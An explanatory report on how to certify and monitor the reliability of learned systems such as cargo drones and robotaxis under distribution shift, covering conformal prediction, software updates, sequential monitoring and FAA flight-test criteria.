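### Changed outcomes

Suppose the drones find their landing site by looking for a white cross, and somebody starts painting white crosses in other fields. The drones now land in the wrong places, even though the weather, the light and the terrain have not changed.

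No calculation based only on earlier flights can guarantee reliability if conditions later change. For example, conditions might stay the same after 1 March and the drones remain 95% reliable, or decoys might appear that day and make every mission fail. The data from before March would be the same in both cases, so any formula that uses only those data would give the same guarantee. A guarantee of 90% would be false in the second case, where reliability is 0%, so the only guarantee that holds in both is "at least 0%".

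Two papers prove formal versions of this for methods that attach a range of possible answers to each prediction. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) proves that no method that always gives a limited range can keep its error rate below a target at every moment under unknown shifts. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers a user who also has new inputs without the correct answers. For the drones, these would be thousands of new photographs of the route, with no record of where drones landed. Even combined with old flights whose outcomes are known, the photographs would still be compatible with more than one failure rate.

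The buyer therefore needs either new flight outcomes or an assumption about opponents. Twenty-nine successful flights after the decoys appear would show 90% reliability again, but only until the opponent changes tactics again. Alternatively, the buyer could assume that opponents can affect at most 5% of missions in the next three months, which adds about five percentage points to the failure rate. The 5% figure is a judgement about opponents, and more test flights would not make it more accurate.

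### What conformal prediction promises

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s, provides a guarantee for a single learned component. Suppose the vision model estimates where the landing marker is. The maker sets aside 99 images, each from a different flight and with a surveyed marker position, and measures the model's error on each. If the 90th smallest error is 3 metres, the maker can promise that on the next image the marker will lie within 3 metres of the model's estimate with at least 90% probability.

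The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the next image comes from the same source as the 99 others, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. The argument works for any model because a worse model leads to a larger radius.

The data must be *exchangeable*, which means every order of the 100 images is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. The condition fails if 99 of the images are consecutive frames from one flight and the last is from another, because the first 99 resemble one another more than they resemble the last.

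Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee is weaker than a reliability claim, partly because it covers a single prediction and a mission needs many. If a landing uses 20 images and the maker wants all 20 errors within the radius on 90% of missions, a safe target is a 0.5% miss rate per image, which requires at least 199 calibration images.

The 90% coverage is also an average over all images. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has memorised 90% of the cases it will meet. It can reach 90% coverage by being right about all of those and wrong about every new one.

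The 90% is an average over possible sets of calibration images. With any one set of 99, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about three points. All 10,000 drones would use the same 3-metre radius, so an unlucky set would lower the rate across the whole fleet.

### Conformal prediction under shift

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended the method to new proportions by giving each calibration error the weight *w* from the fog example. They tested it on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90%, and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of the test points when the mix stayed the same, but only 82.2% when the mix changed. Using the correct weights brought coverage back to 90.8%, but the results varied more between splits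 because the effective sample size was smaller.

Their guarantee requires the true weights, or in practice accurate estimates from many new inputs. It also requires that the same input still lead to the same distribution of outcomes. When the calibration set contains too few examples of a condition, the method gives an infinite radius. For example, if one of 100 calibration images shows fog and 40% of missions encounter fog, a new foggy image carries about 29% of the total weight. That exceeds the permitted 10% error, so the method cannot guarantee any finite radius.

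Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, dropped the requirement to know the shift. The user fixes the weights in advance and gives more to data that probably resemble the present, such as recent flights. For independent data, the coverage then falls short of the target by at most

2 Σ *w̃ᵢdᵢ*,

where *dᵢ* is the total variation distance between data point *i* and the new one, and *w̃ᵢ* is the point's weight divided by the sum of all the weights plus 1. Suppose the maker has 1,000 past images and the distance from the present grows by 0.0001 with each image further back. With equal weights, a promise of 90% could fall to 80%. If each image weighs 1% less than the one after it, the promise falls only to 88%. The price is that the 1,000 images are then worth about 200.

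On Australian electricity-use data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long period, while the weighted version stayed close to it. Barber and colleagues note that their bound is meaningless when the distances are large. After a sudden change, such as the decoy crosses, all the old images may be far from the new ones, in which case the bound allows coverage as low as 0%.

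More recent work has mostly looked for guarantees that need few or no new outcomes. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) bounds the loss of coverage using new inputs without their correct answers. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) calibrates on labels that the model itself gives to the new inputs. The method reduced the loss of coverage on standard image sets, but the ranges of possible answers grew, and the theory assumes a limit on how far the images of each class have changed. This is consistent with the impossibility results, since a user without new outcomes has to accept wider ranges or stronger assumptions. A valid guarantee can be too imprecise to use, for example when a drone cannot land because it can locate the landing marker only to within 200 metres.

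Zhou and colleagues instead leave the old model unchanged and use a small set of new cases with known answers to train a second, simpler *audit model* that predicts where the old one will be wrong. They calibrate the final answers on fresh cases, so the average guarantee holds for any audit model, but the guarantee for the difficult cases depends on the audit model. Suppose the target is 90% coverage, the vision model is unreliable on 10% of images, and the audit model puts 2% of all images in the wrong group. The formula then guarantees only 68% coverage on the difficult images.

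### Monitors that abort the mission

A drone can carry a *monitor*, a program that compares camera images with the training data and aborts the mission if the scene is too unfamiliar. The certificate then covers only the missions that the monitor accepts. Suppose that 10% of missions meet unfamiliar conditions, and that the drone fails on 60% of those and 2% of the rest. The monitor aborts 80% of the unfamiliar missions and mistakenly aborts 5% of the familiar ones.

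| Per 1,000 missions | Without a monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Aborted | 0 | 125 |
| Accepted but failed | 78 | 29 |
| Delivered | 922 | 846 |
| Success rate among accepted missions | 92.2% | 96.7% |

The monitor cuts uncontrolled failures by more than half, which lowers the risk to people below, but it also reduces deliveries to 84.6% of requests, short of the required 90%. Whether the lot passes depends on how the contract counts an aborted mission, so the parties have to settle that before the test. A drone that aborts on the ground can fly another day, but a one-way drone that aborts in the air is lost, probably with its crate.

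A maker could pass almost any test of accepted missions by using a monitor that accepts missions only on sunny days, so the certificate needs to state the abort rate as well as the success rate. Flights drawn at random from the operational profile can measure both, but they measure missed detections poorly because only about ten in 100 would encounter unfamiliar conditions. To measure missed detections, the tester needs a separate set of unfamiliar scenes, chosen by someone other than the monitor's developers. If the monitor catches all of 59 independent scenes, it misses fewer than 5% of scenes of that kind, at 95% confidence. The tester can use stored images or a reusable aircraft with the same camera as the drones, so this test need not destroy any drones. The result does not apply to other kinds of unfamiliar scenes.

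The guarantee on a monitor's misses weakens under shift, like any other. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a robot learns a warning region from human feedback about its errors, with a promise that the region will miss at most a share *ε* of future ones. If the distribution of errors shifts by a distance *d*, the limit becomes

*ε* + (2*d* − *d*²) × *N*/(*N* + 1),

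where *N* is the number of errors in the calibration data. With *ε* = 10%, *N* = 50 and *d* = 0.1, the region could miss up to about 29% of errors. This formula is cautious. If all the calibration errors come from one distribution, a simpler bound applies, which *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves for a different use. It adds *d* only once and gives 20%.

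Zhou and colleagues point out that a shift in the inputs does not always harm the model, so a detector of unfamiliar scenes may abort missions that would have succeeded. The detector also does not help when a familiar scene leads to a new outcome, as when a decoy cross in a field looks exactly like the crosses in the training data.

### Dud rates in tests and in the field

The cluster munitions discussed here have no learned components, but they provide a long record of products that passed controlled tests and were then used in very different conditions. Each weapon scatters many small submunitions, and clearance teams later count the *duds*, the ones that failed to explode.

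Before the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army test-fired a sample from each lot of artillery rounds and rockets. About 2–3% of the artillery submunitions were duds, within the Army's limit of 5%, according to *Operation Desert Storm* (1993), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. These tests did not include extreme temperatures for artillery rounds, but they did for some lots of rockets, whose dud rates ranged from 2% to 23%. The 23% lot was cooled to −25°F (−32°C) before the test, though four other lots did about as badly at normal temperatures, and the Army withheld them. Engineers attributed about a fifth of the rocket duds they analysed to the angle at which the submunition hit the ground, and suspected gusts of wind and uneven terrain. The Army kept no data on dud rates during the war, so nobody could compare the test results with performance in use.

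GAO's *Military Operations* (2002) reports that the Pentagon tested almost 67,000 land mines designed to destroy themselves after a set time. The tests took place at a proving ground over 14 years and left no live mines, and the Pentagon claimed a reliability of 99.99%. At that rate, about 12 of the roughly 118,000 mines that US forces used in the Gulf War should have failed. A clearance contractor reported 1,977 failures in one of seven sectors of Kuwait.

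If the contractor's count is right, at least 1.7% of the mines failed, about 170 times the claimed rate. Chance cannot explain the gap, because a 1.7% failure rate would have produced more than 1,100 failures among the 67,000 mines tested. The Pentagon disputed the count, which includes 746 mines of one type, although it says it fired only 432 of that type. Without those 746, the rate is still about 1%. The forces may also have used more mines than they recorded, or used some incorrectly, and the proving ground may have defined failure more narrowly than the contractor did.

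Army documents are also inconsistent with the 99.99% figure. GAO quotes a 1998 field manual, according to which 2–5% of mines fail to self-destruct as intended. It also quotes other manuals with warnings of lower reliability on sand, snow, hillsides, vegetation and hard surfaces.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024) finds a similar but smaller gap for submunitions. It lists soft ground, trees, air temperature and age among the causes of failure. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against these weapons, reported an even smaller gap in Kosovo.

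| Munition | Failure rate from tests or makers | Failure rate in the field |
|---|---|---|
| CBU-87 cluster bombs, Kosovo | 4–6% | 7% |
| Cluster munitions in US stockpiles | 2–5% | 10–30% |
| Self-destructing mines, Kuwait | 0.01% | at least 1–1.7%, if the contractor's count is right |

Field figures also have errors, because clearance teams count the duds but often have to estimate how many munitions fell. *M85: An Analysis of Reliability*, a report on one type of submunition by Colin King Associates, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and Norwegian People's Aid, concludes that current tests may have little or no value for predicting the risk to civilians. That seems too strong as a general rule, given the Kosovo figures. But the gap between test and field failure rates varies too much for a buyer to correct for it with a standard safety factor. A cargo drone that fails on 2%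 of test missions would still meet its 90% reliability requirement if the failure rate rose by half in use, would only just meet it if the rate rose fivefold, and would miss it badly if the rate rose fifteenfold.

Field results for small drones with learned guidance are harder to interpret because, as Steckler reports, drone autonomy still requires significant pilot involvement. The Ukrainian estimate that 70–80% of drones with AI-assisted navigation reach their targets therefore measures pilots and software together. A pilot who loses the video feed to jamming may climb or turn back, but the cargo drones have no pilot, so their success rate under jamming could be much lower.

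The buyer could measure the effect of jamming by flying some drones with it and some without, in random order over the same routes and days. If jamming cuts the success rate from 95% to 75%, about 50 independent flights of each kind would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those flights would use up $500,000 worth of drones, and the result would apply only to the jammers in the test.

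## How can a certificate be kept valid as units, models and missions change?

A test result describes the drones, the model version and the missions as they were during the test. Afterwards the drones age in a warehouse, the maker retrains the vision model, and customers open new routes. Engineers call these changes *drift*.

### Ageing, wear and replacement parts

The cargo drones don't fly long enough to wear out, but they age in storage. Batteries lose capacity, seals harden and connectors corrode. Armed forces have the same problem with missiles and ammunition, which may be stored for decades and can be used only once. They usually handle it with *surveillance sampling*, in which inspectors draw a random sample from the store every year or so and fire it or take it apart.

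A buyer who draws 59 drones a year for five years uses up 295 drones, worth about $1.5 million, or 3% of the lot. The buyer has to order them at the start, because the maker may have dropped the design by the second year. If 1% of the drones are defective on delivery and the share grows by two percentage points a year, a sample has a 45% chance of containing a defective drone on delivery, 83% after one year and 95% after two. One defective drone is therefore weak evidence of ageing, and inspectors learn more from the sequence of samples. If five yearly samples contain 0, 0, 1, 3 and 6 defective drones, 10% of the last sample is defective, and only that sample describes the drones that the buyer will launch next. Pooling all five samples gives 10 defective drones out of 295, or 3.4%, which is below a 5% limit and hides the increase.

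Routine deliveries can replace some of these tests. If the warehouse ships its oldest drones first, each week's flights show how drones of that age perform, and the younger ones are probably no worse. A reserve that nobody flies doesn't provide this information.

Heating parts can reveal the effects of storage sooner. According to the Arrhenius law, raising the absolute temperature from *T*₁ to *T*₂ speeds up a chemical reaction by a factor of exp[(*E*/*k*)(1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)], where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *E* is the reaction's activation energy. A month at 55°C is equivalent to 12 months at 25°C if *E* is 0.7 electronvolts, but only six months if *E* is 0.5. A wrong value of *E* can therefore make the estimated shelf life wrong by a factor of two. Heating also does not reproduce the effects of damp or salt air.

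Reusable drones wear out. Their owner can record how many missions each airframe has flown and limit the certificate to the range that the test covered. If no test drone flew more than 200 missions, a claim about the 201st is an extrapolation.

Repairs can create a mixed lot, just as a second camera supplier does. If a depot replaces 3,000 swollen batteries with another brand, inspectors need a new sample from the repaired drones, and they can draw it only if the depot recorded which drones it repaired.

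### Testing a new model version against the old one

A software update is a bigger change than a new battery, because it alters every drone at once. Strictly, each retrained model is a new system without a test record. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat retraining as a repair and warn that evidence from the previous configuration may no longer be valid. They advise retesting the affected parts, but retraining can change a model's response to any image, so nobody can list those parts in advance.

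Flying the two versions in pairs, on the same route at the same time, can halve the 435 flights of each that it takes to detect a rise in reliability from 90% to 95%, because fog or a headwind then affects both drones. Suppose the pairs turn out as follows:

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 89% | 1% |
| Old version fails | 6% | 4% |

The versions give different results in only 7% of pairs, and only those pairs show which version is better. With McNemar's test, the standard method for such comparisons, about 217 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That takes 434 drones instead of 870, which saves nearly $2.2 million.

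Often the buyer only needs to know that the new version is not much worse than the old one. If the two versions are equally reliable and their results differ in 3% of paired trials, about 74 paired trials are usually enough to rule out a drop of five percentage points at 95% confidence. Ruling out a drop of two points takes about 464.

Running the old and new versions on stored images from earlier flights costs almost nothing and exposes gross mistakes. However, the old version steered those flights, so after the point where the new version would have turned differently, the recording shows places it would not have reached.

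Makers can also issue updates faster than anyone can test them. Suppose a new version appears every two weeks and the crew can fly in one independent set of conditions a day, so the 29-flight test takes 29 days. By the time a version passes, the maker has issued two newer ones. Crews at several sites could finish sooner, but testing 26 versions a year at 29 flights each would still use up 754 drones, worth $3.8 million. The 179-flight plan, which is fairer to the maker, would use up 4,654 drones a year, almost half of the lot. The buyer can either accept one or two updates a year and live with known flaws in between, or try to count some of the old version's record towards the new one.

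### How much of the old record carries over

An assessor can become too optimistic about a new software version even if it is certainly at least as good as the old one. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao showed in 2020 that this happens when the assessor takes beliefs about the old version as the prior for the new one, then updates them with successful tests of the new version.

Suppose the buyer thinks the old model is equally likely to fail on 1% or on 20% of missions. In the first case the new model also fails on 1%, and in the second it fails on 5%. The new model then succeeds on 29 missions in a row. A buyer who applied the old beliefs to the new model would almost rule out a 20% failure rate and expect a failure rate of 1.0%. The correct figure is 1.9%. The improvement made the worse case harder to detect, because a model that fails on 5% of missions has a 23% chance of succeeding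 29 times in a row.

Zhao and colleagues extended their worst-case prior to two versions. The assessor states a confidence *θ* that the old version's failure rate is at most a goal *ε*, and a confidence *φ* that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has had *m* successes and the new one *n*, with no failures. If the old version could conceivably be perfect, the assessor's confidence that the new version's failure rate is within a limit *p* is at least *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*), where

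- *a* = (*φ* + *θ* − 1)(1 − *ε*)^(*m* + *n*), for the case in which both versions meet the goal;
- *b* = (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^(*m* + *n*), for the case in which both are at the limit;
- *c* = (1 − *φ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*, for the case in which the old version is perfect and the new one is at the limit.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to a self-driving car whose old version has just driven 69 million miles without a death, the distance it needs when *θ* = 90%. If the assessor is certain that the update did no harm, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% about 170 million. If *φ* is 10% or less, no distance is enough.

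For the cargo drones, suppose the buyer is 90% sure that the old version fails on at most 2% of missions, and wants 95% confidence that the new one fails on at most 10%. The table shows how many straight successes the new version needs.

| Straight successes of the old version | Buyer is 90% sure the new one is no worse | Buyer is 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 17 | 3 |
| 30 | 18 | none |
| 100 | 34 | 6 |

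A longer record for the old version eventually makes the new one harder to certify. A hundred clean flights make it more likely that the old version is perfect, and so more likely that only the new one is flawed. The buyer who is 90% sure then needs 34 flights, compared with 29 in a conventional test that ignores the old record.

The maker's record of past updates is probably the best evidence for *φ*. If two of its last 20 updates made the drones less reliable, a *φ* above 90% is hard to defend.

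### Trends across versions

A maker may argue that its drones have improved steadily and will go on improving. In 1964 J. T. Duane of General Electric noticed that when engineers repeatedly test a machine and fix its faults, total failures divided by total test time tends to fall along a straight line on logarithmic scales. Larry Crow later turned this into a statistical model for the US Army. The expected number of failures after *t* hours or flights is *λt*^*β*, so the failure rate is *λβt*^(*β* − 1), which falls as *t* grows if *β* is below 1.

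Suppose 20 of a maker's first 100 test flights fail, and 50 of the first 400. Then *β* is about 0.66. The average failure rate so far is 12.5%, but under the model the current rate is 0.66 × 12.5%, or 8.3%, and should fall to 5% after about 1,760 flights in total.

The model suits a machine whose engineers remove one fault at a time without changing anything else. Retraining changes all the parameters together, so a version that has learned to recognise snow may perform worse at dusk. If the next update raises the failure rate to 25%, five of the next 20 flights will probably fail, but the model's estimate will rise only to about 9%. Zhao and colleagues make the same objection to using such trends for safety decisions. A downward trend does not mean that every update is an improvement, and the prediction for the latest update matters most.

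The best public data for such models come from California, where companies testing self-driving cars must report disengagements. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) fitted several growth models to the reports from December 2017 to November 2019 in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*. Pan and colleagues later fitted a simpler trend to the same data.

| Company | Cars | Miles driven | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Trend found by Pan and colleagues |
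|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2.7 million | 224 | 12,100 | not distinguishable from zero |
| Cruise | 304 | 1.3 million | 154 | 8,300 | improving |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191,000 | 43 | 4,400 | improving |
| Zoox | 32 | 98,000 | 58 | 1,700 | flat |

Waymo's estimated disengagement rate fell by about 2% a month, which would be 40% over two years. But the monthly disengagement counts varied about twice as much as random, independent events would. After Pan and colleagues allowed for this, the 95% interval for the two-year change ran from a fall of about 70% to a rise of about 30%, so 2.7 million miles were not enough to show whether the cars had improved.

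The evidence that Pony AI improved is also weak, because all of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little, which made the early rate look high. For Waymo and Pony AI, a flexible curve fitted the data clearly better than any of the standard growth models, so reliability probably did not change as smoothly as those models assume.

Hong and colleagues also found no sign at any of the four companies that some cars disengaged more often than others after allowing for mileage. We would expect this if the shared software caused most disengagements. But Waymo's cars averaged fewer than two disengagements each, so the analysis could have missed moderate differences.

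Disengagements are also a poor measure of safety. Zhao and colleagues point out that a nervous test driver may take over when nothing is wrong, while another may miss a danger that happens to cause no harm. Drivers may also pay less attention as the software improves, and their inattention would then lower the count.

### Giving a few drones the new version first

In a *staged release*, the buyer installs an update on a small part of the fleet before updating the rest. Suppose the old version fails on 5% of missions. The buyer installs the new one on 100 randomly chosen drones, flies them on the same days and routes as the others, and plans to halt the release if ten or more fail. If the new version is just as good, the buyer halts by mistake 3% of the time. If it fails on 15% of missions, the buyer halts 94% of the time, after losing about 15 drones when a full release could have lost 1,500.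 But if it fails on 7%, the buyer halts only 16% of the time, and releasing it to the rest of the lot loses about 200 more deliveries than keeping the old version.

A short stage can also miss flaws that depend on rare conditions. If the new version fails whenever fog and snow coincide, which happens on one day in 50, a two-week stage has a 75% chance of including no such day, whether it uses 100 drones or 1,000. The stage would have to last 149 days to have a 95% chance of including one, and by then a maker that releases a version every two weeks would have issued ten more. A small stage is also unlikely to expose problems that appear only at scale, such as the queue of requests that held up Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut.

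### Monitoring missions as they happen

Whatever causes the drift, a buyer who records the outcome of every mission can watch for a rising failure rate. If the rate rises from 5% to 10%, a single test on a date fixed in advance needs about 150 missions for an 80% chance of detecting the change. But the buyer doesn't know when the rise will come, and wants to check the results every day. Repeating an ordinary test every day would raise too many false alarms, for the same reason that extending an acceptance test after each failure passes too many bad lots.

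The solution is to bet, as in Chen and Weng's method for certifying robots. Here the buyer bets against the claim that the drones fail on at most 5% of missions. The buyer's wealth starts at 1. Each failure doubles it, and each success multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 20. Statisticians call the wealth at any moment an *e-value*. If the failure rate is 10% from the start, the wealth reaches 20 after about 160 missions on average.

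A *confidence sequence* presents the same information as an interval containing all the failure rates that such bets have not yet ruled out. With 95% confidence, it contains the true rate at every moment, whereas an ordinary interval has this guarantee for only one moment.

Simple bets react slowly if the failure rate rises late. Over 500 good missions the wealth typically shrinks to about 1/4,000, and it then takes about 560 missions at a 10% failure rate to reach 20. The remedy is to reset the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This is a form of *CUSUM*, a control chart that factories have used since the 1950s. False alarms will then eventually happen, so the buyer sets a higher threshold. With a threshold of 1,000, false alarms come at least 1,000 missions apart on average.

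Simpler control charts work with batches. If the buyer plots the number of failures in each week's 100 missions and draws a limit three standard deviations above the 5% average, the alarm goes off at 12 failures.

| Method | False alarms if the rate stays at 5% | Missions needed to notice a rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One test, on a date fixed in advance | 5% chance | about 150 |
| Bets, with the rise present from the start | at most a 5% chance, ever | about 160 |
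| Bets with resets (CUSUM), rise at any time | at most one per 1,000 missions on average | about 300 |
| Weekly chart of 100 missions | about one in 230 weeks | about 340 |

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay in detecting a rise is shorter when the rise is larger. A betting chart tuned to each case takes about 45 missions to detect a rise from 5% to 20%, and about 1,600 missions, or 16% of the lot, to detect one from 5% to 7%.

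These figures assume that missions fail independently. If 100 drones take off in fog and 40 fail, the wealth passes the threshold in one morning, even though the certified mix of conditions included fog. The buyer can avoid this by making one bet per group launch and comparing the group's failure rate with the rate certified for that weather.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a monitor that ignores harmless changes. It works in three steps:

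1. Calculate an upper bound on the failure rate from the original test.
2. After each new outcome, update a lower bound on the failure rate in service, using a confidence sequence.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance chosen in advance.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, even if conditions keep drifting, as long as the outcomes are independent. In one experiment, a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits was tested on altered ones. Shifting the digits, which people barely notice, was the only alteration that consistently did significant harm. In another experiment, which used photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest fog did significant harm.

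A small acceptance test weakens this monitor. If five of 100 test flights failed, the upper bound in the first step is about 11%, so a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10% will almost never trigger an alarm. The buyer can run a larger test or, as Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest, replace the first step with a fixed limit. With a limit of 10%, an alarm means the fleet no longer meets its requirement.

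The method needs the true outcomes of at least some missions, though they may arrive late. Expendable drones often don't provide them.

### Drones that fail without reporting

Cargo drones that crash into a forest often cannot send a final message, so the success rate among drones that report can overstate the fleet's reliability. Suppose the buyer launches 1,000 drones and learns that 670 succeeded and 30 failed, while 300 never reported. The success rate is 96% among the drones that reported, but the rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 67%, if the other 300 all failed, to 97%, if they all succeeded.

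More launches don't narrow this range. With only 100 launches and the same proportions, sampling error lowers the 95% bound further, to about 58%. A buyer can get a valid lower bound by counting every unreported drone as a failure, but drones that are 95% reliable can then show 90% reliability only if no more than about one in 20 missions succeeds without a report.

Following up a random sample of the missing drones narrows the range much more. Suppose the buyer picks 60 of the 300 at random, sends people to find them or calls the recipients, and learns that 24 delivered their crates. The estimated success rate for all 1,000 launches is then 67% + 30% × 0.4 = 79%, give or take about four points. The sample must be random because the drones that are easiest to find probably came down close to the target.

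Telemetry, a radio link that reports the drone's position and state in flight, reduces the number of unknown outcomes. If it cuts them from 30% to 5%, the range of possible success rates narrows to five points. But jamming and hills can block the radio on the missions most likely to fail. For cargo, the recipient is a better source, since a hospital knows whether its crate arrived. A reusable aircraft that follows some of the launches can also record why a drone failed.

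Missing reports can also hide drift. Suppose 90% of successful drones report back but only 20% of failed ones do. If the failure rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the success rate among drones that report falls only from 97.6% to 94.7%, while the share that never reports rises from 17% to 24%. The buyer should monitor the share of missing reports and, when it rises, look for causes other than a higher failure rate, such as a faulty radio.

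### The robotaxi record

Robotaxis avoid most of these problems because they come back and their owners must report crashes. They also have the longest public service record of any vehicles that run on learned software. Waymo publishes its crash rates on non-freeway streets in five American metropolitan areas. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers in the same areas | Difference |
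|---|---|---|---|
| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

An independent study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports this. It was done by IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, and covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

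Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' argument that comparing new cars full of sensors with a human average that includes old cars and distracted drivers mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations, playing down unusual failures and traffic jams.

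Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on road safety as it is, which includes drunk drivers and old cars. It also cites an insurance study, carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which it had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021. That answers much of the objection about old cars, though Waymo took part in the study. Nobody has a comparable rate for sober, attentive drivers, because no one records how many miles they drive.

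The benchmark has other gaps. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police, although this share may vary between cities. The comparison leaves out freeways, so it does not cover the closures and construction zones that led to two of Waymo's 2026 recalls. These gaps could change the percentages, but they seem unlikely to account for a fivefold difference in injury crashes.

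For certification, a bigger problem than the benchmark is that Waymo pools the results of all its software and hardware releases, because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each part. Readers can partly undo this by subtracting older totals. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) gives 0.58 injury crashes per million miles over 68.6 million miles in Phoenix up to December 2025. Waymo's later figure is 0.56 over 92.1 million miles. The additional 23.5 million miles had about 12 injury crashes, or 0.5 per million. With so few crashes, the true rate for those six months could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9, so we cannot tell from this record whether the newer software is better or worse than the old.

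If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes across the whole fleet, Waymo would need to drive about 13 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The fleet drives about two million miles a week, according to Infobae, so that would take six or seven weeks. Detecting a doubling in the rate of serious injuries would take about 800 million miles, three times as far as all versions together have driven.

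Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo does not yet compare them separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. The 271 million miles are close to the 275 million without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show that a system matches human drivers, but they cover many versions and include at least one death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died when another car struck him, according to crash reports cited by Tucson.com.

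## What do regulators and military buyers require now?

To certify a small delivery drone in the United States, the maker has to fly it for an agreed number of hours without a serious failure. For attack drones, the US Defense Department instead holds competitions and orders from the companies with the best scores. A regulator or buyer could base a reliability claim on either kind of result, but would have to make assumptions that are only partly checked under the published rules.

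### The FAA's flight test

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally certifies an aircraft design against detailed engineering rules. Few of those rules suit small drones, so the agency writes separate criteria for each model. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) apply to the Flirtey F4.5, a 38-pound (17 kg) drone. Its maker wanted to use it to deliver medical supplies and packages, with one pilot supervising up to 20 drones at a time.

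The maker first describes the planned operations, including the weather, routes and airspace, and then flies the drones in those conditions. No flight may end in a loss of control, a departure from the permitted area, an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area, or a *loss of flight*, meaning that the drone did not complete its flight as planned. A parachute landing outside the recovery area counts as a failure even if nobody was nearby.

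Several of the rules prevent errors that spoil reliability tests. Once an aircraft begins the test, the maker must report all of its flights, so it cannot leave out a crash. The mix of routes and flight profiles must represent the planned operations, and the test must include the worst combinations of 13 listed factors, such as wind, weight and temperature. The aircraft must go through the roughest handling and shipping that the maker allows in service. The test must not depend on exceptional pilot skill, and the ground equipment must not be better than the minimum specification.

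The reporting rule applies only once an aircraft enters the test. Before then, a maker can fly the same routes with other aircraft. This is ordinary debugging, but it also lets the maker pick out its best-performing airframes.

The 13 factors are a minimum, and they suit motors and batteries better than a vision model. Only weather, darkness and perhaps route complexity affect what a camera sees. The list omits ground cover, a low sun and fields that resemble the landing site. The FAA lets the maker prohibit flights in weather the drone cannot handle, which keeps the operational profile close to the tested one. But the agency defines adverse weather as rain, snow and icing, which arguably leaves out a clear day over a snow-covered field, where the cargo drones' model goes wrong.

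### No acceptable failure rate

When one commenter asked the FAA what percentage of failures it would accept, the agency replied that no percentage was acceptable in testing. Another asked whether the tests were meant to show compliance with a quantitative safety objective, and the FAA answered that the maker should demonstrate durability and reliability "through a successful accumulation of flight testing hours". *Airworthiness Criteria*, published in the Federal Register in 2024, sets the criteria for Wing's Hummingbird, a 15-pound delivery drone. The airline pilots' union asked for these criteria to include a maximum failure rate for essential parts, but the FAA declined to include a numerical reliability for any part.

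A test without failures still allows for some failures in service, and the number of test hours determines how many. The published criteria do not state that number. The FAA explains only that it depends on where the drone will fly. A drone spraying crops in the countryside needs fewer hours than one delivering packages in a city. The agency settles the details with each applicant, and according to the Federal Register, they depend on the reliability level the applicant has proposed to meet. Each drone therefore probably has a reliability target that is not in the public criteria.

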